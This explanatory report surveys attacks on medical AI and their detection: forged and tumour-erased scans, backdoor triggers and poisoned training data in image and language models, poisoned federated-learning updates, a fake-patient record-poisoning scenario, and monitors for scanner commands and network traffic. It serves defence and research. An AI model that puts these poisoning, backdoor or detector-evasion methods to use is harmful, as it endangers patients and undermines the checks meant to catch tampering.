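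Mirsky and colleagues next told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The warning helped somewhat with added cancers, which still passed as real in 60% or 70% of cases (the paper gives both figures). It hardly helped with removals, which succeeded in 87% or 90%. The radiologists also became suspicious of healthy tissue, and in five of 23 judgements about unaltered places they reported a removed cancer.

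The study is small and its generator is now old, so these rates don't predict how well readers would detect forgeries today. The difference between added and removed tumours is still useful because it recurs in tests of software. Removing a tumour leaves only ordinary-looking lung, without the suspicious lesion that an added tumour gives a reader to inspect.

### Generated mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test on mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained a model to recognise breast cancer, and it classified 363 of 438 test images correctly. They then used GANs to make a forged version of each image with the opposite diagnosis. The forgeries changed the model's answer for 251 of the 363 images it had classified correctly, or 69.1%. Removing signs of cancer changed the answer for 42 of 44 images, and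 adding them changed it for 209 of 319.

The model's AUC was 82% on the genuine images and 94% on the forged ones, where Zhou and colleagues counted the disease the forger meant to show as the right answer. The model ranked forged images by apparent disease more reliably than real images by actual disease.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them forged, was real. Afterwards they studied 100 genuine images, each beside its forged version and a picture of the differences, and then judged 440 new images.

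| Reader's experience | Forgeries spotted before training | Forgeries spotted after | Genuine images recognised before | Genuine images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped only the reader with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years spotted more forgeries but no longer recognised half of the genuine images, and the least experienced reader got worse at spotting forgeries. All of them viewed the images at reduced resolution, and their only task was to look for fakes, which differs from a radiologist's normal work.

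### Do radiologists recognise synthetic X-rays?

General-purpose chatbots can now produce X-rays, so a forger no longer needs to train a GAN. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study, led by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, that tested 17 radiologists on 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of images without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. Only seven of the 17 realised that synthetic images were present, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they correctly classified 75% of the images in that set as real or synthetic, and 70% in a second set with chest X-rays from a specialised generator, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

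More experienced radiologists did no better. Surprise may have been part of the problem, since 76% of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays (Blum, 2026, *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*). As with the mammograms, the radiologists could still read the fake images. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that they identified the medical findings about equally well in real and synthetic images, with roughly 92% accuracy.

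According to RSNA, the synthetic X-rays often looked too perfect, with smooth bones, very straight spines and symmetrical lungs. Those clues help less if the forger starts from a real patient's X-ray, because most of the anatomy is then genuine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. Two commercial models each produced diseased chest X-rays from a written description alone and from a description plus a real, normal X-ray. Four radiologists detected 56.1% of the images made from a description alone but only 34.0% of those made with a real X-ray. Overall, they caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real ones.

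The radiologists did better when they could compare a fake with a real image. Wang and colleagues took the fakes that each radiologist had missed, limited to those made from real X-rays, and showed each one next to a genuine X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked the fake in 79.1% of pairs for one model and 84.4% for the other, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Radiologists in hospitals seldom have such a pair. Synthetic images also made up 80% of the main test, so the results give little indication of how often a reader would notice a single forgery among thousands of genuine X-rays.

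### The traces that software looks for

Crude forgeries are easier to spot. Mirsky and colleagues had a program paste ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans, and a radiologist identified all ten but also suspected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted tumours cut across airways, had visible edges and didn't match the noise around them. Forensic detectors look for similar inconsistencies that are too faint to see.

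Some of these traces come from how image generators work. Many start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages. The simplest way to enlarge a row is to copy each value, so that 3, 7, 5 becomes 3, 3, 7, 7, 5, 5, and every second difference between neighbours is zero. Later layers of the network smooth this out, but often leave a faint regular pattern that a scanner wouldn't produce. A detector can measure the differences between neighbouring pixels, or convert the image into frequencies, where a repeating pattern shows up as a peak. Different kinds of generator leave different patterns, so a detector that has learned the traces of GANs may miss images from a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise.

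Other detectors check whether the **noise** matches the scanner. They smooth the image $x$ with a filter $D$ and keep what the filter removed:

$$r = x - D(x)$$

Suppose this remainder has a standard deviation of 20 brightness units in most of the lung but only 8 in one small block. Someone may have filled that block with generated tissue, which tends to be smoother. A forger can add noise to match the surrounding variation, as the CT-GAN program does, but real CT noise also has a texture because the scanner computes each image from many overlapping measurements. That computation also makes detection harder. Mirsky and colleagues tried a method that recognises a digital camera's fixed noise pattern, and it didn't work on their forged CT scans without adaptation.

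A detector can also learn **only from genuine scans**, as in the reconstruction filter described earlier. One recent example, Back-in-Time Diffusion, runs a single noise-removal step of a diffusion model on the scan and measures how much each part changes. Genuine tissue should stay nearly the same, while forged tissue should shift towards the patterns the model learned from genuine scans. The detector needs few or no examples of forgeries, which helps when new generators appear every few months. However, *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reports that it works well on added tumours but poorly on removed ones. A patch of generated healthy lung is statistically close to real healthy lung, so the model changes it little. This is a serious weakness, since erasing a tumour could leave a patient's cancer untreated.

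### HexMIL, step by step

A forged nodule occupies a tiny part of a CT scan, which can contain more than 157 million points. Pontorno and colleagues designed HexMIL to find that part without having anyone outline it in the training scans. It works as follows:

1. Cut each slice of the scan into overlapping squares, 64 pixels wide.
2. Use a neural network to turn each square into 512 numbers that describe its texture.
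3. Give each square a weight and combine the squares into a summary of the slice.
4. Add the slice's position, give each slice a weight, and combine 32 slices into a summary of the block.
5. Calculate the probability that the block contains a forgery. For a longer scan, repeat this for every block and keep the highest probability.

The weights are the important part. If $h_n$ is the description of square $n$ and $s_n$ is a relevance score that the network learns to calculate from it, the weight $\alpha_n$ and the slice summary $\phi$ are

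$$\alpha_n = \frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \phi = \sum_n \alpha_n h_n$$

A slice of 512 by 512 pixels gives 225 squares. With a plain average, one suspicious square would contribute only 0.4% of the summary. With learned weights, if that square scores 6 and all the others score 0, its weight is $403/(403 + 224)$, or 64%. In the tests on unfamiliar generators, a version of HexMIL that used plain averages had an AUC of 74.9%. Learned weights raised this to 86.7%, and adding information about each slice's position raised it to 92.0%.

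Pontorno and colleagues used forgeries from four generators, each of which had both added and removed nodules. They trained HexMIL on forgeries from one generator and tested it on those from the others. The table gives the AUCs as percentages.

| Trained on | Tested on pix2pix | Tested on CycleGAN | Tested on diffusion model | Tested on CT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | – | 91.6 | 99.3 | 88.4 |
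| CycleGAN | 97.1 | – | 98.3 | 94.2 |
| Diffusion model | 98.7 | 90.1 | – | 90.5 |
| CT-GAN | 85.1 | 86.4 | 84.2 | – |

The choice of training forgeries clearly matters, since HexMIL did worst after training on CT-GAN. That training gave an AUC of only 85.1% on the other pix2pix forgeries, even though CT-GAN is also built on the pix2pix design. A detector trained on forgeries from one generator evidently may not work as well on those from a similar generator.

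Pontorno and colleagues also trained existing detectors on the same data. TruFor, which uses noise, averaged 80.3%. NPR, which detects traces of enlargement, averaged 73.4%, and FreqNet, which uses frequencies, averaged 62.9%. The best of the older detectors, ManTraNet, reached 82.9%. These methods process each slice separately, and most were developed for ordinary photographs, so HexMIL may have done better partly because it was the only one designed for this task.

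HexMIL's weights also show where it found the evidence. The point with the highest weight lay inside the forged region 70.6% of the time, so a radiologist who checked only that point would look in the wrong place in about three in ten forged scans. One alternative design had a slightly higher AUC of 93.5% but pointed to the right place only 6% of the time.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and its main results combine added and removed nodules, so they don't show whether HexMIL overcomes the weakness on removals. The first stage of training uses the nodule's known position to pick out the forged slices, although Pontorno and colleagues describe the training as needing only a label for each whole scan. All the scans, genuine and forged, come from one public collection of lung CTs, so performance on other organs, hospitals and scanner settings is unknown.

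Newer collections are broader. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) introduced six types of images from twelve generators and a detector that reportedly outperformed human experts. *CTForensics* (2026) provides 75,990 CT images for testing detectors across ten generators. The benchmark in *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the forgeries discussed here. It contains genuine scans that text-guided image editors have altered to add or remove signs of 19 conditions.

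### Compression, resizing and AI reconstruction

Forensic detectors rely on the finest detail in an image, and ordinary processing changes that detail. Shrinking the row 3, 3, 7, 7, 5, 5 to half its length gives 3, 7, 5, which removes the repeated values the generator left behind. Enlarging a genuine scan can create a similar trace, so it may look generated. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail in blocks of eight by eight pixels, which weakens both the scanner's noise and the generator's traces and adds a faint grid.

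Mirsky and colleagues point out that hospitals usually store scans without the kind of compression used for photographs. This helps detectors that depend on noise, but it rules out methods that look for breaks in a compression pattern. Copies exported for a referral or a second opinion may be compressed or resized, and the main HexMIL experiments don't include either change. Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect tampering was a digital signature from the scanner, which doesn't depend on traces in the image.

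AI reconstruction could be harder to deal with. Many newer scanners use a neural network to compute the image or to clean up a low-dose scan. The network changes the noise and may enlarge images internally in much the same way as a generator, so a detector could flag an entire untampered scan. Reconstruction could also make a forgery harder to find, because a smooth generated block stands out less when the tissue around it also looks smooth. Published measurements of either effect are hard to find. Until they exist, a hospital that sets its threshold on images from all its scanners, as suggested earlier, should include images from every reconstruction setting.

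## Can poisoned training data or a hidden backdoor be found?

The detectors described so far inspect images that arrive once a model is in use. Data poisoning happens earlier, so the model can give a wrong answer even when a patient's scan is genuine. Finding it requires examining the training images, the updates that hospitals send when they train a model together, or the finished model's answers. Researchers have found poisoned images very accurately in small public datasets, but those tests used a far larger share of poisoned images than a big clinical collection might contain.

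### Why normal accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor

Manufacturers test a model on images it didn't see in training and count the correct answers. A backdoor hardly affects the result, because the test images don't contain the trigger. Even if one test image in 1,000 happened to contain it, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A backdoor's trigger can be as small as 3 by 3 pixels. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) used a trigger of that size to plant a backdoor in a model that looks for several diseases in chest X-rays. The attacker had to change the training images but did not need to take part in the training itself.

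Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, measured how such an attack affects ordinary accuracy. The experiment used PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection of chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, with 4,708 training images labelled healthy or pneumonia. Tamang put a white square in the corner of some pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them healthy. In the table, attack success is the share of new pneumonia X-rays that the model classified as healthy after the square was added. The figures are averages over five training runs.

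| Poisoned images | Accuracy on normal X-rays | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 2.9% |
| 47 (1%) | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| 235 (5%) | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| 471 (10%) | 75.6% | 100.0% |

The model trained with 47 poisoned images did as well on normal X-rays as one with no backdoor. Accuracy dropped only in the last row, largely because one of the five runs reached just 46.8%, for reasons Tamang couldn't establish.

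When poisoning harms one group of patients, belonging to that group acts as the trigger. A manufacturer could notice the harm by calculating accuracy separately for each group, if the test set includes enough of those patients. But the result would look like ordinary bias and wouldn't show whether anyone had caused it deliberately.

### Outliers in the model's internal features

A small square barely changes an X-ray's pixels, but it can change the model's internal features a lot, because the model has learned to treat the square as strong evidence for the attacker's label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to give every training image a **spectral score**. They take all the images with the same label and calculate

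$$s_i = \big((z(x_i) - \bar{z}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $z(x_i)$ is the list of features for image $i$, $\bar{z}$ is the average list for images with the same label, and $v$ is the direction in which those images' features vary most. If a label contains two separate groups of images, that direction tends to run from one group to the other.

Suppose nine clean images lie at 0 along this direction and one poisoned image lies at 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned image scores 81. If there are five of each, the average is 5 and every image scores 25. The score therefore works only when poisoned images are a minority within their label.

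Tran and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones with the target label, and then:

1. trained a model on everything;
2. calculated the spectral scores;
3. removed the highest-scoring images from each label, 1.5 times as many as they expected to be poisoned;
4. trained a new model on the rest.

In the main results, this often removed all 250 poisoned images, and in the worst case it left 57. The trigger then worked at most about one percentage point more often than on a model trained without poisoned data. The score didn't work on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between photographs hid the trigger. The score still worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets". That is mildly encouraging for medicine, where a label such as "healthy" may cover images from many scanners.

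Tamang applied the same score to the chest X-rays, along with a second method called **activation clustering**, which reduces each image's features to ten numbers and splits the images with each label into two groups. If the smaller group contains 35% or less of the images with that label, the detector flags every image in the group.

| Poisoned images | Spectral score, AUC | Clustering, detection rate | Both combined, AUC |
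|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 98.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 235 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 471 | 89.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

Clustering raised no false alarms on the unpoisoned X-rays. The combined score did better than the spectral score alone, but Tamang didn't show that it was better than clustering alone.

In one run with 235 poisoned images, only 73 of them (31.1%) were among the 235 images with the highest spectral ranks. The way Tamang combined the rankings was probably the cause, rather than the score itself. Tamang ranked each image against others with the same label and then merged the two lists, so the top 5% of the combined list contained roughly the top 5% of each label. All the poisoned images were X-rays labelled healthy, and that label had only about 72 of the top 235 places. A hospital would face the same problem, because it wouldn't know which label the attacker had chosen and would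 have to search them all.

The methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 when Tamang poisoned 10% of the whole dataset. The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, but clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images and the spectral score had an AUC of 54.5%, close to chance. The poisoned images made up exactly half of their label, above clustering's 35% limit, which is probably why clustering didn't flag them. Tamang doesn't explain the spectral score's failure, but the formula gives this result when the poisoned and clean groups are the same size. Tran and colleagues' mathematical guarantee also applies only when poisoned images make up less than half of the label.

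In two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, clustering also wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images. The runs differed only in the random starting point of the training.

Tests on a visible square in tiny images are fairly easy, and Tamang didn't try triggers designed to evade detection. Both limitations are common in the field. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, found that over 73% of the evaluations used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and that hardly any included an informed attacker. It also tested selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, and they performed substantially worse.

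### Looking for 250 images in a million

Poisoned data is harder to find in a large training set. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), the review behind the newspaper article discussed earlier, gives the example of an insider who adds about 250 poisoned images to a collection of a million. That is 0.025% of the total, or one-fortieth of the lowest share Tamang tested.

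If a detector scores all the images and the hospital reviews the most unusual 1%, it will review 10,000 images, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Even with a perfect ranking, 39 of every 40 reviewed images would be harmless. At 30 seconds each, the review would take about 83 hours. If the detector put only 150 of the poisoned images in that 1%, the other 100 would stay in the training set, and Abtahi and colleagues consider 100 potentially enough for an attack.

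Reviewers would also need to know what to look for. They might notice a pneumonia X-ray labelled healthy, but some attacks leave the labels correct. Deleting all 10,000 images without looking would be quicker and would remove only 1% of the data. However, some unusual images show rare diseases, which the model may have few other chances to learn.

The ranking itself is likely to be worse when poisoned images are rare. Tran and colleagues proved that the spectral method can separate the two groups if

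$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the clean and poisoned images, $\sigma$ is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label. With a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11 times $\sigma$ apart. With 250 poisoned images in a label of 500,000, they must be about 110 times $\sigma$ apart. The method may still work at smaller distances, but nothing guarantees it.

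### Does the number of poisoned images matter more than their share?

The earlier claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, whatever the size of the dataset, comes from Abtahi and colleagues' review of 41 studies. If it is right, diluting the poisoned samples with more data doesn't protect a model.

The best direct evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,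 so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained existing models. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The experiments didn't test whether backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Making a model write gibberish may also be easier than making it give plausible but false medical advice.

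None of these experiments involved image models. Abtahi and colleagues state that backdooring an image model takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether it is trained on 10,000 images or a million, and cite *BadNets*, a 2019 paper by Gu and colleagues. The experiments by Tamang and by Tran and colleagues can't test this claim, because neither varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. They do show that the number needed varies. In Tamang's tests, 47 images were enough. In the main CIFAR-10 results from Tran and colleagues, 250 images gave success rates from 74.2% to 99.8%, depending on the trigger and the labels. The range of 100 to 500 is therefore a rough guide, and a hospital with fewer than 100 suspicious images shouldn't assume it is safe.

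Training repeats clean images as often as poisoned ones, so Abtahi and colleagues' explanation that repetition makes the number of poisoned images matter more than their share of the data is doubtful. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues retrained Llama with only one pass through the data. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned examples.

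### Checking the updates from hospitals that train together

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' images and sends the changes in the model's weights, called an update, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the updates and sends the new model back for another round. It never sees the images, so it can't calculate a spectral score for the whole collection, but it can look for unusual updates.

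The review article *Federated learning* gives a simple rule for doing so. The coordinator removes an update $u_i$ if its distance from the current shared model $f_t$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\lVert f_t - u_i \rVert > \theta$$

Other methods limit the influence of unusual updates without deciding who is malicious. Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 2.00 to one weight. The last hospital pulls the average up to 0.48, but the median is 0.11. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is also 0.11. A method called Krum compares whole updates and keeps one that lies close to many of the others.

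These methods have trouble when honest hospitals treat different kinds of patients. A children's hospital, for example, might send an unusual update because its patients are unusual. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) identifies large differences between sites as a major obstacle to finding poisoned updates. If the threshold for rejecting updates is strict, the coordinator may exclude the hospital whose data would make the model work for children.

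An attacker can also stay within the normal range. If the fifth hospital proposes 0.13 instead of 2.00, none of these methods will treat the value as unusual, but the hospital still pushes the weight slightly in its chosen direction and can do so again every round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that calculate poisoned updates to pass the common checks. Some newer defences look for subtler signs. FLDetector, for example, checks whether each participant's updates are consistent from one round to the next.

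*Secure yet fragile* tested backdoor attacks on jointly trained medical models. When the coordinator simply averaged the hospitals' updates, a backdoor worked on up to 99.93% of triggered images in PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, and up to 100% in TissueMNIST, which shows kidney cells. An alternative called FedPer, which keeps part of each hospital's model local, cut attack success to 0% on abdominal scans but remained highly vulnerable on TissueMNIST. These figures measure how often the attack worked, not how often a detector would have identified the malicious hospital.

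How much a test can show also depends on the type of poisoning. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* blended random noise into one site's MRI and CT scans, at levels of 10%, 50% and 100%, to make the shared model worse for everyone. Ordinary tests should reveal that kind of damage but wouldn't reveal a backdoor. Detection also depends on what the attacker knows. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* assumes an attacker who knows how the coordinator combines updates but can't see how the defence responds. With that feedback, the attacker could adjust each update until it passed.

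Abtahi and colleagues consider methods such as the median and Krum inadequate against sophisticated attackers, but still recommend them as the main defence for federated learning. This is reasonable if the aim is to make an attack harder rather than impossible.

### Comparing independent and older models

A hospital that buys a finished model usually has neither the training images nor the updates, but it can compare the model's answers with those of other models. If an attacker poisoned one company's training data, another company's model should give a different answer when the backdoor takes effect. The hospital can also use an older version of the same model for comparison, if the company trained that version before the poisoning.

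Abtahi and colleagues propose a system of this kind called MEDLEY. It runs several different models on the same cases and measures how often their outputs normally disagree. It then looks for changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients. If one company's model disagrees with all the others, staff should suspect that model. If current models from different companies agree with each other but not with older versions, medical practice or equipment has probably changed.

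Monitoring how often two models disagree is better suited to detecting widespread harm than an attack on a few chosen patients, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the models read 10,000 X-rays a month and normally disagree on 4%, or 400. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 20 in either direction. If an attacker triggers a backdoor for five patients, the total rises to 405, which is too small a change to notice. But suppose poisoning affects a group of 500 patients, for whom the models normally disagree about 20 times. If disagreements in that group double to 40, chance is an unlikely explanation. Staff might find the five patients by reviewing every disagreement individually, but that is a lot of work every month.

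The comparison also fails if the models share a flaw. Two companies may build their products on the same pretrained model or public dataset, and if that model or dataset was poisoned, both products could give the same wrong answer.

MEDLEY has not been validated as a poisoning detector. Abtahi and colleagues call all their proposed configurations theoretical and leave false-alarm rates, staff workload and computing requirements to future research. For poisoned X-ray data, their first choice of defence is input checks together with spectral signatures, with MEDLEY as the backup.

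### How long could poisoning go unnoticed?

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years. These estimates are expert judgements about eight hypothetical attacks, not measured delays. The table summarises the attacks and the researchers' confidence in each scenario.

| System | How the attacker poisons it | Estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
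| Pneumonia X-ray model | Insider adds images through the PACS | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Insider falsifies the feedback used in training | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider submits fake feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Jointly trained tissue classifier | One hospital sends poisoned updates | Over 1 year | Medium |
| AI note-taker and the models trained on its notes | Recruits pose as patients | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
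| Organ allocation | Insider alters past allocation records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage | Insider alters records of past crises | Over 1 year | Low |
| Pretrained medical model | Attacker poisons it at the supplier | Over 1 year | Medium |

A medium rating means that studies in related fields support the scenario. None of the eight scenarios was rated high, which would have required direct evidence from healthcare. The reasoning behind the long delays is still plausible for organ allocation, because there are relatively few transplant patients and it takes years to learn how long they survive.

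### Does privacy law prevent detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to find. Their main example is the fake-patient attack, in which an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. The total cost is $20,000 to $200,000. AI note-takers add the stories to the medical records, and the hospital later trains its models on those records. Each visit looks legitimate, so staff could discover the script only by comparing patients.

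Abtahi and colleagues write that HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) restrict such comparisons unless the patients consent or the hospital has another clear legal basis. They describe a paradox in which a hospital needs evidence to take legal action but can get it only through the restricted analysis.

Their own paper later weakens the argument. It acknowledges that HIPAA permits hospitals to use patient data for healthcare operations and that the GDPR allows processing for legitimate security interests. It calls the remaining difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

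The laws broadly support that more modest version. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to review records of activity on their computer systems. Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is necessary and proportionate. It is less clear whether this interest covers a search for fake patients, since they don't break into computers. Health data also need a separate justification under Article 9, and the public-health ground that Abtahi and colleagues cite depends on EU or national law, so whether it applies may vary by country. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Flagging a record for staff to examine isn't normally such a decision, but automatically refusing to treat the patient could be.

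Most of the checks above don't require anyone to investigate patients in this way. Spectral scores use image features and labels, and update checks use changes in a model's weights, so neither needs a patient's name. The data may still count as personal under the GDPR, but a hospital can run a spectral check on its own images without sending them anywhere. Abtahi and colleagues report that most institutions avoid large-scale anomaly detection on identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules, so their caution may be a bigger obstacle than the law itself.

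## How are device commands, network traffic and model outputs watched?

Once a clinical AI system is in use, a hospital can also monitor the equipment around the model and the model's answers. Commands to a scanner may reveal tampering before an image exists, and network traffic may reveal an intruder who hasn't yet reached the images. The model's answers over weeks or months may reveal a problem that no single case would show. This monitoring doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data.

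### Checking commands to a CT scanner

A technician sets up a CT scan on a host computer, which sends instructions to the gantry, the ring around the patient that holds the X-ray tube. Each instruction contains many settings, such as the amount of radiation, the motor speed and the length of the scan. Malware on the host computer, a software bug or a technician's mistake could change these settings and harm the patient.

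Mahler, Shalom and colleagues (2020), in *A Dual-Layer Architecture for the Protection of Medical Devices from Anomalous Instructions*, describe a detector that checks each instruction on its way to the gantry. It works in two layers:

1. The first layer is an anomaly detector that compares the settings with those of past instructions. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop AI technique to protect medical devices from anomalous instructions* gives the example of 100 times the usual radiation.
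2. If the first layer raises no alarm, the second uses the settings to predict what kind of scan or patient they are meant for. It compares this prediction with the scan the technician selected or with the patient's record, and raises an alarm if they differ. For example, settings that are normal for an adult could be dangerous for an infant.

Fixed limits on each setting can't replace this check. *Method and Device for Protection of Medical Devices from Anomalous Instructions* (2023), a patent application that describes the same experiments in more detail, points out that some procedures need high values. Some scanners already reject settings outside certain limits, so the detector looks for instructions within those limits that could still do damage.

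The second layer needs a reliable description of the intended scan. If the description came from the host computer, malware there could falsify it to match a harmful instruction. The patent application therefore proposes sending it over a separate, private channel. It also suggests connecting the detector through one-way optical links, with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Data can't travel backwards through such a link, which makes it much harder for an intruder to attack the detector.

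### How well the two layers worked

Mahler and colleagues recorded 8,277 instructions from a CT scanner in a working hospital. For the first layer, they tried 14 unsupervised algorithms, which learn what is normal without labelled examples of attacks. One measures an instruction's distance from the most similar past instructions, and another measures how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. Three of the 14 combined the scores of the four best individual algorithms. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of the normal training instructions would exceed it.

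The recordings contained no known attacks, so the researchers used three kinds of instruction as stand-ins:

| Stand-in | Number collected | Why it counted as unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration by maintenance staff | 216 | Nobody should use these settings on a patient |
| Harmful commands that an expert entered with no patient present | 59 | Nobody should use these settings on a patient |
| Scans repeated on the same patient for no apparent reason | 404 | The first scan may not have served its purpose |

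After data cleaning, the first-layer test contained all 275 instructions from the top two rows, 206 from the repeated scans and 764 normal ones. The best algorithm, which averaged four scores, caught all 275 but none of the 206 from the repeated scans, for a detection rate of 57.2%.

The paper reports its results as F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and detection rate $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

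The first layer alone had an F1 of 71.6%. With the counts above, this implies about 12 false alarms among the 764 normal instructions (1.6%).

Adding the second layer raised the F1 to between 82.3% and 98.8%, depending on how specifically the system described the intended scan. The classifier made almost no errors when it identified only the body part or the way the scanner moved. Its F1 was lower for the type of study (89.5%) and the exact protocol (81.9%). It confused similar scans, such as abdomen and chest-with-abdomen, but not abdomen and head. Each such error on a normal instruction causes a false alarm. When the second layer used the type of study, the overall detection rate rose to 94.7%, but false alarms also increased.

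The results for repeated scans are weaker evidence than they seem. A technician might repeat a scan because the patient moved, even though the settings were correct. According to the patent application, the test also appears to have counted a repeated scan as detected if the classifier correctly recognised its type, on the assumption that the technician had wanted a different type. If so, the results measure how well the second layer recognises scan types, and only indirectly how well it would catch a wrong scan.

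The first layer's perfect score also calls for some caution. Almost four-fifths of the instructions it caught were calibration commands, which may be easier to recognise than a careful attack, and the researchers chose the best algorithm by its results on the test set. These experiments used only scan type as context, so they didn't test the infant case.

This detector protects a scanner and the patient in it. It helps a diagnostic model only indirectly, by catching wrong settings that can produce images the model misreads. If an attacker erases a tumour from the images after the scan, as in the CT-GAN experiments, the detector misses the change because the commands to the gantry are all normal.

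### Why each device needs its own traffic baseline

A network detector learns which machines a device contacts, how often, how much data it sends and which protocols it uses. One baseline for all devices can work reasonably well in most office networks, but a hospital network contains infusion pumps, scanners, laptops and laboratory machines, which have little in common.

Suppose an infusion pump normally sends 2 megabytes an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a CT scanner sends 4,000. One day the pump sends 50 megabytes in an hour. Compared with its own history, the pump scores

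$$s = \frac{50 - 2}{0.1} = 480$$

and any sensible threshold would raise an alarm. On a baseline for the whole network, 50 megabytes is unremarkable, because the scanner sends 80 times as much.

Old medical equipment suits this approach because it does few things. In his Help Net Security interview, Preuveneers says such devices usually communicate with a small, fixed set of machines over known protocols. If a scanner has contacted only the PACS and the manufacturer's maintenance server for a year, a connection to a third machine stands out even if it carries little data. A doctor's laptop contacts new addresses every day, so a new connection from it is much less suspicious.

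Some evidence suggests that medical devices differ enough for a separate baseline for each to be useful. Mashnoor and Charyyev (2024), in *Network Traffic Analysis of Medical Devices*, recorded the traffic of eight devices, including glucose and blood-pressure meters, while using 51 of their functions. Each device had distinctive network and Bluetooth traffic. But eight devices are a small sample, and attacks on a device can be hard to detect even if its traffic is distinctive.

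A hospital also has to choose between a baseline for each device and one for each class of device. A class baseline draws on more data and can cover a new pump from its first day. An individual baseline can fit that device's normal behavior more closely, but it takes time to build.

A hospital should collect monitoring data passively, by copying traffic already on the network. Preuveneers warns that active scans, which send test messages to devices, can crash fragile equipment.

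Network baselines are most useful against attackers who have to move around the network or guess passwords before they can do harm, as in the attack on the MONAI Label server. They are less useful against someone who already controls a machine that normally handles scans. If that machine sends a forged scan of the usual size to the usual archive at the usual time, the traffic matches the baseline.

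### Most test traffic comes from laboratories

Studies of such detectors usually call networked medical devices the internet of medical things (IoMT). *Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection for IoMT Networks* (2025) compared machine-learning algorithms and then ran the seven best live on a laboratory network. Some detected attacks well, and all used less than 1% of the processor's capacity. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least on a network of that size.

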